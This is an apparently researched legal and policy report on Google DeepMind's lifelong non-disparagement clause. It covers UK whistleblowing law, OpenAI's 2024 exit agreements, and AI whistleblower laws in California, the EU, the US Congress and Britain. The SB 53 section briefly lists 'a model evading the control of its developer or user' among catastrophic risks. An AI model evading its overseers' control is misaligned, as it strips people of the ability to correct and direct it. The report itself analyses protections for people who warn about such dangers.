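A lifelong clause mostly matters to people who have left, and the Act also covers them because its definition of a worker includes someone whose employment has ended. In *Woodward v Abbey National* (2006), the Court of Appeal used that definition to protect a former employee from retaliation after she left.

The law can also protect a disclosure made after the job ends. Doyle Clayton's *Whistleblowing Laws Apply to Disclosures Made After Termination* (2013) describes the case of Onyango, a solicitor who complained to an official body about his former firm. The firm then reported him to the solicitors' regulator, alleging forgery and dishonesty. A tribunal refused to hear his claim because he had complained after leaving. Thompsons' *protected employment* explains that the Employment Appeal Tribunal overturned this decision because nothing in the statute limits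 protection to disclosures made during employment.

The Employment Appeal Tribunal considered this point more recently in *Dr Christopher Day v Lewisham and Greenwich NHS Trust* (2025). Day, a junior doctor, had raised concerns about patient safety at a London hospital. More than four years after he left, the hospital trust published statements about the legal dispute that followed. The judge held that the Act could protect a former worker in that position, though not every former worker in every dispute. Day's appeal still failed. The original tribunal had found that the trust issued the statements to win a "PR battle", not because of his disclosures.

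Google could use the same argument if it publicly attacked a former researcher who then claimed retaliation. The argument would help Google less if it sued the researcher for breaking the clause. Section 43J does not depend on the employer's motive, so the researcher would only have to show that the statement was a protected disclosure.

Parliament has also passed a broader ban on terms that silence workers, but it covers only harassment and discrimination. The new section 202A will void any term that stops a worker speaking about either. Thompsons' *Non-Disclosure Agreements* notes that this includes non-disparagement clauses. The ban will come into force in September 2027 and will not apply to existing agreements, according to Crossland Solicitors' *Employment Rights Act 2025*. A DeepMind researcher with a concern about AI safety or military work would still have to rely on the 1996 Act.

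### Three things a former researcher might say

Suppose Google has released a model that tells some diabetic users to skip their insulin, and a former DeepMind researcher describes the problem to a newspaper. The disclosure is probably protected if the researcher reported the fault before leaving and Google did nothing. It concerns a continuing danger to people's health, and the earlier report meets one of the conditions in section 43G. The users can be abroad, since the Act covers dangers anywhere in the world. The researcher must not be speaking for personal gain, so selling the story could forfeit the protection.

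The researcher's case is weaker if they told the newspaper before anyone else. They would then need one of the other two grounds, or would have to persuade a court that the failure was exceptionally serious. A model that could kill its users might well meet that test, but the researcher would not know until a judge decided.

A vaguer statement may get no protection. The Act protects disclosures of "information", and in *Kilraine v Wandsworth London Borough Council* (2018) the Court of Appeal held that a statement needs enough factual content to tend to show one of the listed failures. "Google released this model too early" probably doesn't have enough. A former employee who keeps to mild, general criticism to stay out of trouble could therefore be easier to sue under a non-disparagement clause than one who makes a specific and damaging allegation.

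If the researcher says that Google's contract with the Pentagon is lawful but immoral, that is almost certainly not a protected disclosure. Immorality is not on the list in section 43B, and the researcher has conceded that nobody is breaking the law. If the clause covers opinions about Google, section 43J leaves it in place.

A small change in what someone says could alter the answer. A researcher who explained that a targeting system often mistakes civilians for soldiers would be describing a danger to people's safety. Someone who voiced Sofia Liguori's belief that Google was complicit in genocide would be alleging a crime, and the statement could qualify even if mistaken, provided the belief was reasonable and the statement contained enough facts. But those facts may be classified, and under section 43B a disclosure does not qualify if making it is a criminal offence, as revealing military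 secrets often is.

The hardest case is a researcher who tells a newspaper that internal tests found a model dangerous, and attaches the results. The results make the warning far more credible and remove any doubt that it contains information, but attaching them breaks the confidentiality agreement. If the disclosure meets all the conditions, section 43J overrides both that agreement and the non-disparagement clause, so the outcome depends on whether publishing the results was reasonable.

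In deciding that, a court must consider who received the information, how serious the danger is, whether it continues and how Google responded to any earlier report. It must also ask whether the disclosure broke a duty of confidence that Google owed to someone else, such as a customer. A researcher who gave a specialist reporter the two pages that proved the danger would have a fair chance. Posting the whole file online would be much harder to defend, especially if it explained how to misuse the model.

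Courts have ruled both ways in earlier cases. In the High Court's *Linklaters v Mellish* (2019), a law firm's former marketing director had promised to keep its information confidential until it became public. Moore's *Protect your Confidential Information* reports that the court did not let his freedom of expression override that promise. But in *Cream Holdings v Banerjee* (2004), the House of Lords lifted an order that had stopped a newspaper publishing allegations from a former financial controller, who had taken copies of company documents when she left. The Lords thought the subject was of serious public interest.

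How the researcher got the results matters too. In *Bolton School v Evans* (2006), a teacher broke into his school's computer system to show that it was insecure. The Court of Appeal held that the Act protected his report of the problem but not the break-in. A researcher who downloaded restricted test results before resigning could therefore face a claim over the download even if the disclosure qualified.

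### What Google would have to do in court

To enforce the clause, Google would have to sue the former employee for breach of contract and ask the court to order them to stop speaking (an injunction) or to award compensation for Google's losses (damages).

British judges sometimes order people to keep a promise not to criticise. Imraan Ladak, the former chief executive of Pertemps Medical Group, signed a settlement with the company in December 2018 and later accused it of a large fraud on the National Health Service. In July 2019 the High Court temporarily barred him from making "adverse or derogatory comments" about the company, although he argued that he was a whistleblower. Employment Cases Update's *Pertemps Medical Group Ltd v Ladak [2020] EWHC 163 (QB)* (2020) summarises a later ruling, in which the judge thought the company would probably prove a breach of the settlement but allowed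 for any protected disclosures that Ladak might identify.

Google could cite that case, though its position would be weaker. Ladak had agreed to his terms to end a dispute, and the company also accused him of harassment. Judges give considerable weight to such settlements, particularly when both sides had lawyers. In 2018 the Court of Appeal temporarily stopped the Daily Telegraph from publishing allegations made by several employees who had settled their claims, partly because they had taken independent legal advice. Many DeepMind researchers accepted a standard term when they joined, perhaps without legal advice.

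To silence someone before a trial, Google would also have to satisfy section 12 of the Human Rights Act 1998. In a 2026 case reproduced by Open Court Data, a judge explained how the test varies with the type of claim. For many injunctions, a company need only show a serious issue to try, that damages would not be an adequate remedy, and that the balance of convenience favours an order. If the order would restrain publication, section 12(3) also requires the company to show that it is likely to win at trial, which usually means more likely than not, as the House of Lords held in *Cream Holdings*.

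Section 12(2) of the Human Rights Act makes it difficult to get such an order without the researcher's knowledge. A company must normally take all practicable steps to notify the person it wants to silence, or show compelling reasons for not doing so. In another judgment, published by the National Archives, the judge noticed that a company's lawyers had asked for an urgent order without mentioning the Act.

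Suing for breach of contract would still give Google an advantage over suing for libel. In a libel case, a court will not normally grant an injunction before trial if the defendant says the statement is true and intends to prove it. Truth is not automatically a defence to breaking a promise to stay silent, so the clause most exposes critics whose statements are true.

Substantial damages would be harder to obtain. Google would have to prove that the criticism caused a financial loss, for example that a customer cancelled a contract because of an interview. Linking one researcher's remarks to the revenue of a company as large as Google would be very difficult, and if Google failed, the court might award only a token sum. OpenAI's 2024 release gave it a claim on the former employee's equity, which was a far more usable threat than a lawsuit for damages. Nothing reported about the DeepMind clause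 suggests a similar penalty.

Legal costs are the more serious danger for an individual. The losing side in an English civil case usually pays much of the winner's costs, so a researcher who lost could owe far more for Google's legal costs than in damages. Even a researcher who won would probably not recover everything they had spent.

The obstacles for Google are mainly practical. Suing would draw more attention to the criticism, and the company might have to hand over internal documents relevant to whether it was true. A lawsuit would also alarm current researchers, whom Google is keen to keep, so I think a claim over ordinary criticism is unlikely. A claim over leaked technical files is much more plausible, but Google would probably rely on the confidentiality agreement for that and would hardly need the non-disparagement clause.

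### What a promise not to enforce is worth

A Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who criticise Google after leaving. English courts, like American ones, can sometimes hold a company to such a promise under a doctrine called promissory estoppel, if the other side has acted on the promise and going back on it would be unfair.

The doctrine normally works only as a defence, which is what a former researcher would need if Google sued. If they had heard the assurance, resigned and then given an interview, they could rely on what the executive had said. An injunction is also at the judge's discretion, and few judges would be sympathetic to a company that had told its staff to speak freely and then tried to stop them.

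The argument has several weak points, however:

- The researcher must prove what the executive said. A recording or an email would make this much easier than colleagues' memories of a meeting.
- The promise must be clear. "We don't enforce this" could describe past practice and leave the future open.
- The researcher must have relied on it. Anything that Liguori said before the executive spoke in early November cannot have been a response to the assurance.
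- Google can often withdraw such a promise by giving reasonable notice. It could then insist on silence again, though punishing people for what they had said in the meantime would be difficult.

An amended contract avoids nearly all of these problems. If Google and the researcher sign a document deleting the clause, there is no promise left to enforce or withdraw. For former employees, Google could use a deed, a formal document that binds the company even if it receives nothing in return. An email would prove the wording of a promise, but many contracts provide that only a signed written change counts, and in 2018 the Supreme Court held in *MWB v Rock Advertising* that such provisions are generally effective. A researcher may then have to rely on estoppel to hold Google to an informal promise.

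A signed document is also useful outside court. A researcher can show it to a newspaper's lawyers, a publisher or a new employer, any of whom may be nervous about the clause. A cautious lawyer would find an executive's assurance less convincing. The change to existing contracts that DeepMind employees requested would therefore have legal value even if Google intends to keep its word.

### Whether an unenforceable clause still silences people

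Nobody outside Google can easily test the DeepMind employee's claim that an unenforceable clause must be there to intimidate people. Economists have studied a separate question, whether unenforceable non-compete clauses change behaviour.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts*, by Evan Starr, J.J. Prescott and Norman Bishara (2020), used a survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force to compare workers who had signed similar non-competes in states that enforce them and states that don't. Workers with non-competes were less likely to leave for a competitor in both groups of states. About 40% of them said the non-compete had been a factor in turning down a competitor's offer, and the share was similar in states that would not enforce it.

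The workers surveyed were not randomly assigned non-competes, so employers may have used them for workers who would have stayed anyway, and statistical controls can't entirely rule that out. But the workers' own explanations are harder to dismiss, since many cited an unenforceable clause as a reason for refusing a job.

Ignorance of the law explains some of the effect. In *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability* (2024), Prescott and Starr found that most workers with unenforceable non-competes wrongly believed a court would uphold them. When the researchers told some respondents what the law in their state was, their beliefs and what they expected to do changed, but the clause still affected their decisions. Some may have feared a lawsuit even if they would win it, or felt they should keep a promise they had signed.

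If people still worry about a clause after learning that it has no legal force, as in that last experiment, Google's assurance that it won't use its clause will probably reassure only some DeepMind staff. Deleting the clause would leave them with much less to worry about.

Non-competes are an imperfect comparison because they affect a worker's career and speech clauses mostly don't. A worker who ignores a non-compete gets a new job, perhaps with a higher salary, and the new employer may help with the legal bills. A researcher who criticises Google usually gets only the satisfaction of having warned people and often has nobody to help with legal bills, so a smaller threat may be enough to keep them quiet. But DeepMind researchers can afford better legal advice than most of the workers in the survey, and those who feel strongly about a danger may accept risks they would not take for a pay rise.

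*Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, by Jason Sockin, Aaron Sojourner and Evan Starr (2022), offers some evidence about speech itself. It examines workers' reviews on the website Glassdoor after California, Illinois and New Jersey restricted the use of NDAs to conceal unlawful conduct. In industries where NDAs were common, workers' ratings of their employers fell and their reviews contained more negative information. This suggests that NDAs had been holding back criticism, even on a site where people post anonymously, and that changing the law can help, which makes the findings on non-competes a little less bleak. But anonymous complaints about a workplace are very different from a named researcher's warning about a dangerous model.

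OpenAI's former staff are a closer match to DeepMind's, and they argued over this in 2024 in the LessWrong comments on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of OpenAI's agreements, thought that enforcing it would have looked extremely bad for the company, and that its main effect therefore depended on how constrained people felt. He guessed that some had felt quite constrained, while others might not have noticed the clause when they signed. He imagined that many who later took leadership positions had been prepared to ignore it.

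His critics replied that being willing to break the agreement did not help the public unless people announced it, because otherwise nobody could know whether to trust what they said about OpenAI. One commenter added that even a case the former employee would probably win carried a huge risk and cost, so it was still a meaningful deterrent.

Hilton did not want to accuse anyone of a serious breach of trust without clear evidence that the agreement had influenced them. A critic asked how anyone could get such evidence about a person who had kept quiet. Another participant suggested looking for someone in a position of trust who had made a bland statement about OpenAI and later turned out to have known something bad that only the non-disparagement clause, not ordinary confidentiality, had stopped them from saying.

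That would be a good test, but few cases could pass it, because outsiders would have to learn what the person knew and why they had withheld it. Hilton was right to be careful about accusing individuals. His critics had the better argument about the clause, since a regulator or journalist has to decide how much to trust a former employee long before such evidence appears. The same difficulty applies in London. Liguori spoke despite the clause, so it does not silence everyone, but we can't tell from her case how many former colleagues decided not to speak.

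## How does the DeepMind clause compare with OpenAI's terms and other labs' contracts?

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both obtained promises of silence with no end date, but on very different terms. The OpenAI entries in this table come from leaked company documents. Google has not published its contract, so most of the DeepMind entries rely on news reports.

| | OpenAI's exit papers (until May 2024) | Google DeepMind's London contracts |
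|---|---|---|
| When staff signed | On leaving, with seven days to decide | On joining, often as a condition of the job |
| How long the ban lasts | No end date | For life |
| Who had to sign | Departing employees in general | Some London staff (Google has not said how many) |
| Cost of refusing | Vested units, or a place in future tender offers | Probably the job offer |
| Cost of breaking the promise | Vested units, unlimited damages and OpenAI's legal fees | A possible lawsuit, with no reported equity penalty |
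| Secrecy | Signatories had to keep the terms secret | No reported secrecy term |
| Law and forum | American law, private arbitration | Probably English law, ordinary courts |
| How the terms came to light | Kelsey Piper reported them and published leaked documents | Sofia Liguori broke the clause and shared the contract |

### What the timing and secrecy changed

DeepMind's clause may be legally sounder than OpenAI's terms. In *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one writer called OpenAI's terms "completely unenforceable, with two caveats". The writer argued that a general release does not normally require lifelong silence and that OpenAI gave nothing new in exchange for it.

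The writer had not seen the contracts, and "completely" was too confident, because the equity agreement let OpenAI decide much of what the release contained. But the writer identified a weakness that DeepMind's clause mostly lacks. Recruits who sign when they join get a job in return, and they can read the ban in the contract. OpenAI therefore had the weaker legal claim to people's silence but could put far more pressure on them because it controlled their equity.

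OpenAI's secrecy term made its exit agreements harder to challenge, whereas DeepMind staff could look up their contracts and compare them. Even so, DeepMind's clause had attracted almost no public attention before Liguori resigned. In 2024, people trying to work out which former OpenAI staff could speak freely also asked whether DeepMind used such agreements. A clause can stay out of the news without a secrecy term if few employees reread what they signed years ago.

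OpenAI could have taken a former employee to private arbitration for criticizing it, while Google would probably have to sue in open court, where reporters could follow the case and repeat the criticism.

OpenAI backed down faster. It wrote to former staff six days after Piper's first report, while Google was still looking at changing existing contracts four weeks after The Washington Post's report. Changing an employment contract normally requires the employee's agreement, which explains some of the delay.

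### Losing equity or being sued

OpenAI's exit papers tied employees' vested equity to their silence, but no published account of the DeepMind dispute describes a similar link. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind* (2026), which retells the Washington Post report at some length, says researchers fear that possible legal consequences could lead people to censor themselves, but it doesn't mention a threat to their shares. Such a link may still exist, since a company can put conditions on equity in a separate stock agreement, as OpenAI did.

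Google would also have fewer ways to use equity against a critic. It pays staff partly in publicly traded shares of its parent company, Alphabet. Former employees can sell their vested shares on the stock market, so Google can't block a sale by excluding them from a tender offer. To recover the shares' value, Google would need a contract term that allowed it, and might then have to pursue someone who had already sold the shares and spent the money.

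The main practical difference is who would have to sue. OpenAI controlled its former employees' units and could cancel or freeze them without going to court, so a former employee would have had to sue to get them back. Google would have to sue the researcher, and until it won, the researcher would keep their money and, unless a judge ordered otherwise, remain free to speak.

How much pressure this creates depends on the person's wealth. Suppose, for illustration, that losing a case against Google would cost a researcher $400,000, mostly in legal fees, and that OpenAI would certainly have cancelled the units of anyone who refused to sign.

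- A junior OpenAI employee with $40,000 of vested units would lose $40,000 by refusing. The DeepMind clause would carry the same expected cost if there were a 10% chance that Google would sue and win.
- A senior OpenAI employee with $4 million of vested units would lose ten times as much as the lawsuit would cost. OpenAI's threat would be the more expensive one even if Google were certain to sue and win.

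The loss from OpenAI's threat grows with the employee's equity, while a lawsuit costs everyone about the same. OpenAI's terms therefore put far more financial pressure on people with a lot of vested equity than the threat of a lawsuit does, but the difference is smaller for junior staff.

Expected cost probably understates how frightening a lawsuit is to a junior researcher. Losing $40,000 of units that they could not easily sell would be painful, but owing $400,000 could bankrupt them. Some junior staff at OpenAI also had no equity to lose by refusing the exit papers, because under the standard schedule no units vested in the first year. A DeepMind researcher who left after ten months would still have made a lifelong promise.

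Google has little reason to sue a junior researcher, though, because few people may notice the criticism and the researcher probably couldn't pay much. A lawsuit against a famous scientist is slightly more likely because their criticism could do more damage, but they can usually afford good lawyers and survive losing.

The more units wealthy OpenAI staff had already sold, the more easily they could give up the rest. Someone who had sold $5 million of units could give up another $2 million and remain rich. Daniel Kokotajlo was in a worse position because the units made up most of his wealth. In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) credit media coverage, not the law, with making OpenAI back down. Someone deciding in early 2024 could not have counted on that coverage.

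Neither company is known to have carried out its threat against an AI researcher, so the threat's effect depended on how likely enforcement seemed to employees. OpenAI made enforcement seem very likely by warning departing staff in writing and giving them a deadline. Many DeepMind staff had apparently not thought about their clause for years.

For most employees with substantial vested equity, OpenAI's terms were harsher. Those who signed still risked legal action, since they became liable for unlimited damages if they later criticised the company. DeepMind's clause is worse in one respect, because a researcher who accepted it years ago can't now refuse it, whereas OpenAI's employees could refuse to sign when they left, at great cost, and then speak freely.

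### Whether any other lab has so strict a clause

Steinhorn reports that Liguori found no other frontier lab with such a restrictive non-disparagement clause. That is plausible if the finding refers to the terms labs use now, since OpenAI dropped the clause from its standard exit papers in 2024 and Anthropic began removing similar terms that June. But it would have been wrong in early 2024, when OpenAI's ban also lasted for life and had a much heavier penalty.

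Anthropic's old contracts are the closest known precedent for DeepMind's, because some of them, like DeepMind's, were employment contracts for staff outside the United States. McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who acknowledged the terms in 2024, conceded that using them routinely, even in narrow cases, conflicted with the company's mission. He did not say how long the terms lasted or how many people had signed them, so it is hard to tell whether they were milder than DeepMind's. They may have been stricter in one respect, because a former employee said their agreement barred them from mentioning it.

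Google changed its contracts for new hires much later and, according to Radar Digital, deleted only the part of the ban that applied after employees left. The change therefore doesn't help new hires who want to warn the public and keep their jobs.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, has enforced this kind of promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy, signed a severance agreement with a non-disparagement clause and later published *Careless People*, a memoir critical of the company. Meta went to arbitration and won an order that stopped her from promoting the book. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that the restrictions were still in force in late 2025. At a public event in London, she mimed sealing her lips whenever the conversation came close to Facebook.

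Meta went further against Wynn-Williams than Google is known to have gone against any former DeepMind researcher. But she did not work on AI models, and her case doesn't establish what Meta's AI researchers sign. It does make the fear of legal action at DeepMind easier to understand, because a large technology company was willing to accept bad publicity to silence a well-known critic whose book was already on sale.

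Steinhorn's article does not list the contracts that Liguori compared. Labs rarely publish their employment contracts, and staff may hesitate to share them. DeepMind's own clause had gone largely unnoticed for years, so failing to find a similar clause at Meta, Microsoft or xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, is only weak evidence that they don't have one. Liguori's finding is best treated as a reasonable impression that another leaked contract could overturn.

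### What the labs' whistleblowing policies reveal

Labs are more willing to publish their whistleblowing policies, which explain how staff can report problems and what protection they get. A lab can have a good policy and still ban public criticism, because most reports under the policy go to managers, compliance teams or regulators.

AIWI's *AI Companies* rates six labs on how much they disclose. A company reaches the lowest level just by revealing that a policy exists, and the next by publishing it. The highest level requires evidence, also published, of how well the company's system works, such as the number of reports it receives and what happens to the people who make them.

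All six companies that AIWI rated met the lowest standard, but none had reached the highest. Only OpenAI had published its policy, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and the French lab Mistral had not. The ratings appear to date from before Anthropic published its rules on reporting breaches of its safety policy. AIWI did not rate Microsoft, whose public code of conduct promises not to punish employees for raising concerns. That general promise does not show what Microsoft's AI researchers sign when they leave.

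AIWI says it measures openness, not quality, so OpenAI's top place doesn't mean its staff had the best protection. Transformer criticised the version OpenAI published in October 2024 for giving little detail on protections. Reports also went through the legal team, which would have to defend the company if a dispute reached court. The Information viewed the later version more favourably, and its headline said OpenAI had outdone Anthropic.

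Google also did poorly on quality, placing among the bottom three in a Dutch evaluation of whistleblowing systems at more than 70 companies, cited by AIWI. That result is for Google in general, so DeepMind's own arrangements could be better, but outsiders could not check. Neither Alphabet nor Meta answered when Transformer asked whether they would publish their AI whistleblowing policies.

Some employees don't trust the official channels. In AIWI's anonymous survey of insiders, one person expected a report to lead to "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". A former insider said that managers automatically learned who had taken part in training on whistleblowing. AIWI, which campaigns for stronger policies, gives no figures for how common these views are. When it asked AI companies to publish their policies, one sent it a letter demanding that it stop.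 AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he still hoped to work with it.

Even a generous policy may not help much if nobody can establish why a company dismissed someone. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch, according to Sayidali and colleagues. OpenAI said the dismissal was for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies, and was unrelated to the concerns she had raised. Neither outsiders nor colleagues deciding whether to speak up can tell who is right. Such a case might keep those colleagues quiet even if their contracts let them criticise the company freely.

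Koch (2026) argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that OpenAI's dismissals of researchers that autumn showed the danger of letting labs regulate themselves. Koch heads a group that supports whistleblowers, so he is not a neutral judge of those cases. But his general point holds even if OpenAI was right to dismiss the researchers, because a company that writes the policy, investigates the complaint and decides the punishment is judging its own conduct.

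### Google's American staff

No public report shows that Google's American employees have the same clause. International Business Times attributes it only to some London-based staff. Many people who left Google's American offices have criticised the company, but this does not prove that their contracts allowed it.

Alex Turner is a good example of why that would be unsafe. He worked for DeepMind in San Francisco and left over the Pentagon agreement. In July 2026 he published *Why I left Google DeepMind*, a long essay that criticised senior figures by name. He argued that Hassabis could not truthfully say the company's AI principles were unchanged when they no longer banned weapons work. He also wrote that Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist, should leave because he had signed a pledge in 2018 not to support lethal autonomous weapons. Dean left several weeks later, though he is not known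 to have given the Pentagon agreement as his reason.

An employer could easily call much of the essay disparaging, but Turner does not mention a non-disparagement clause. He may never have signed one, he may have signed one and decided to ignore it, or he may have thought an American court would not enforce it.

His caution on other matters doesn't settle the question either, because someone keeping a personal promise would behave much like someone obeying a confidentiality agreement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he declines to describe most of a private lunch with Dean. He also does not reproduce a staff petition in full, because he had told its signers that it was not public.

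There are some reasons to expect American contracts to differ. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, acknowledged non-disparagement terms only in employment contracts outside the United States. American labour law also protects many employees who discuss their working conditions with one another, so a blanket ban on criticism could cause an employer legal trouble. Neither point shows what Google's American contracts contain, and a leaked contract or a clear statement from Google would be much better evidence.

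Non-compete clauses are a separate restraint on DeepMind's British staff. They have stopped some researchers from joining rivals for up to a year, according to TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025). Google said it used the clauses selectively and that its contracts were in line with market standards. British courts, unlike Californian ones, may uphold such clauses if they are reasonable.

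Non-competes could also delay when researchers can rely on Google's promise not to enforce its ban on criticism. Some senior researchers spend up to a year on paid "garden leave", when they stop working but can't take another job. In Britain, people on garden leave normally remain employees. Since Google's promise covers only people who have left, a senior researcher who resigns in protest might have to wait up to a year before relying on it.

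## Have laws passed since 2024 given AI lab staff a right to warn?

No law passed since 2024 gives AI lab staff a general right to tell the public that a lawful product is dangerous. California and the European Union have instead protected some warnings to officials, and a bill in Congress would do much the same across the United States.

To see where each measure would and wouldn't help, suppose a DeepMind researcher in London believes that a model Google has just released could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus. Google ran every test that the law and its own safety policy require, but the researcher thinks the tests were too easy and tells a newspaper so.

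### California's SB 53

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) became law on 29 September 2025 and took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the most powerful models.

SB 53 protects some warnings about catastrophic risk even if nobody has broken a rule, which the "right to warn" signatories had wanted. But its definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. The model must threaten to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of these:

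- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

The virus would probably qualify, but a chatbot that told diabetic users to skip their insulin would not, however many died, because it fits none of the three descriptions and the deaths would not come from a single incident. The definition also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so it would not cover most warnings about Google's work for the Pentagon.

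Employees may also report breaches of SB 53 itself. The law requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. If a developer breaks its framework, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million.

The new protections cover only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A product engineer who came across such a risk by accident would not qualify, and the definition doesn't mention contractors or former staff. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Other employees can still use California's general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of lawbreaking, not reports of dangers that are legal.

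A covered employee may go to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate or fix the problem, but journalists are not on the list.

SB 53 applies the same limit to contracts. A developer may not "make, adopt, enforce, or enter into" one that prevents a protected report. Because the ban includes enforcement, it should also cover contracts that employees signed before 2026. But a non-disparagement clause that only keeps someone from talking to a newspaper doesn't prevent a protected report, so SB 53 leaves it in force.

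The largest developers must let covered employees report anonymously within the company and must give them monthly updates on the investigation. Developers must share the reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses. These rules meet part of the 2024 letter's second principle, but they don't give staff an independent body to contact. OpenAI issued its broader policy on raising concerns 11 days after the law took effect, and the two are probably connected. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, criticised the law overall but credited it with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

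SB 53 also makes retaliation easier to prove. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. But the rule might not have helped the safety executive OpenAI dismissed in January 2026. She had raised concerns about child safety, according to Sayidali and colleagues, and those would probably not count as a catastrophic risk.

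In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to report unsafe or illegal practices through a portal that accepts anonymous complaints, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The state's whistleblower law covers dangers to public health and safety in general, so the insulin chatbot could qualify. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that wording for AI laws and treats California's as a lower standard. New York's law, too, protects reports to employers and public bodies but not to newspapers.

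### The European Union's protection, and why it mostly misses London

The EU has had a directive protecting whistleblowers since 2019. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, applies that directive to reports of breaches of the Act, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87 Reporting of Infringements and Protection of Reporting Persons* sets out.

In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees general-purpose models, opened a whistleblower channel to employees, contractors, shareholders and managers, according to Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. People can attach documents and answer follow-up questions anonymously through a secure inbox, according to the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Protection from retaliation began only in August 2026, and Digital Watch's *EU unveils AI whistleblower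 tool* pointed out that anyone who used the channel before then risked punishment by their employer.

The directive protects reports of breaches, so in principle it does not cover warnings about a danger that breaks no rule. But fewer serious dangers are lawful in Europe than in America, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which include large-scale threats to public health and safety. A researcher who thought Google's virus tests were too easy could therefore argue that Google had not assessed the risk properly. They would need reasonable grounds for believing this, but would not have to prove it.

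The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press after reporting the breach to a regulator that has not acted in time, normally within three months, or six in some cases. They may go straight to the public if they reasonably believe that there is an imminent danger or that a regulator is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively. The directive covers former staff too, and employees cannot sign these rights away. Protection may still vary by country because, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, some member states may be late in applying the directive to the AI Act.

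A researcher on a French contract could use all of this, but one on a British contract probably could not, because Britain left the EU before the deadline for adopting the directive and never adopted it. AIWI advises that protection from retaliation depends on whether EU law governs the person's contract.

The London researcher can still send an anonymous report to the AI Office, which oversees the models that Google offers in Europe. Their safety would depend on Google not identifying them. If Google did, they would have to rely on British law, and the AI Office is probably not among the regulators the British government has named to receive protected disclosures. A report to the AI Office could therefore be subject to the same strict conditions as a disclosure to a newspaper.

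The AI Act helps London staff indirectly. Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 counts a breach of foreign law as a failure to comply with a legal obligation, so a researcher in London may be able to rely on Google's duties under the AI Act when making a disclosure under British law.

### The bill in Congress

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, who had questioned OpenAI in 2024 about its agreements, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025. It would protect people who report that a company has failed to respond properly to a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if no law forbids what the company is doing. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, considers this the bill's most important provision. The bill also covers reports of security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model.

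The bill would protect many more people than SB 53 does. The Whistleblowing International Network's *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees*, a fact sheet on the bill, lists contractors, unpaid advisers and interns among them. A company could not use a confidentiality agreement to stop a protected report, or force a whistleblower into private arbitration under a contract signed before the dispute. OpenAI's 2024 exit papers contained both confidentiality and arbitration terms.

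The whistleblower would first complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, found that the bill met most of their criteria for a strong law. They warned that it might not protect outside evaluators who test models under contract, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws such as SB 53.

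Like SB 53, the bill covers reports inside the company or to the government. It would let employees give trade secrets to oversight bodies but not to the public. Neither the bill nor SB 53 would protect a former researcher who told a newspaper that a model was dangerous.

Congress had apparently not voted on the bill by early December 2026. Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists six co-sponsors from both parties but no action since the Senate sent the bill to a committee on the day Grassley introduced it. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

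### British proposals

Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced AI models. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a House of Commons report published on 18 November, lists insufficient protection for whistleblowers as one of ten gaps in Britain's AI safety arrangements. The committee can only recommend changes, and the government has not yet proposed a whistleblowing law for AI.

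The committee had begun its inquiry in October by hearing from former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to four companies, including Google DeepMind, according to *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Such a hearing offers one way around a non-disparagement clause, because parliamentary privilege prevents a company from suing witnesses over their evidence. But researchers can testify only if a committee agrees to hear them, and the privilege may not protect them if they repeat their remarks to a reporter.

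In late November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, brought forward the government's ban on silence terms in harassment and discrimination cases, which it had planned for September 2027. The MP Layla Moran (2026) says in *NDAs must never be used to silence victims* that she had asked him to do this a week earlier. The ban is now due in January 2027, according to Kerr (2026) in *UK employers (including game studios) to be prevented from using NDAs*.

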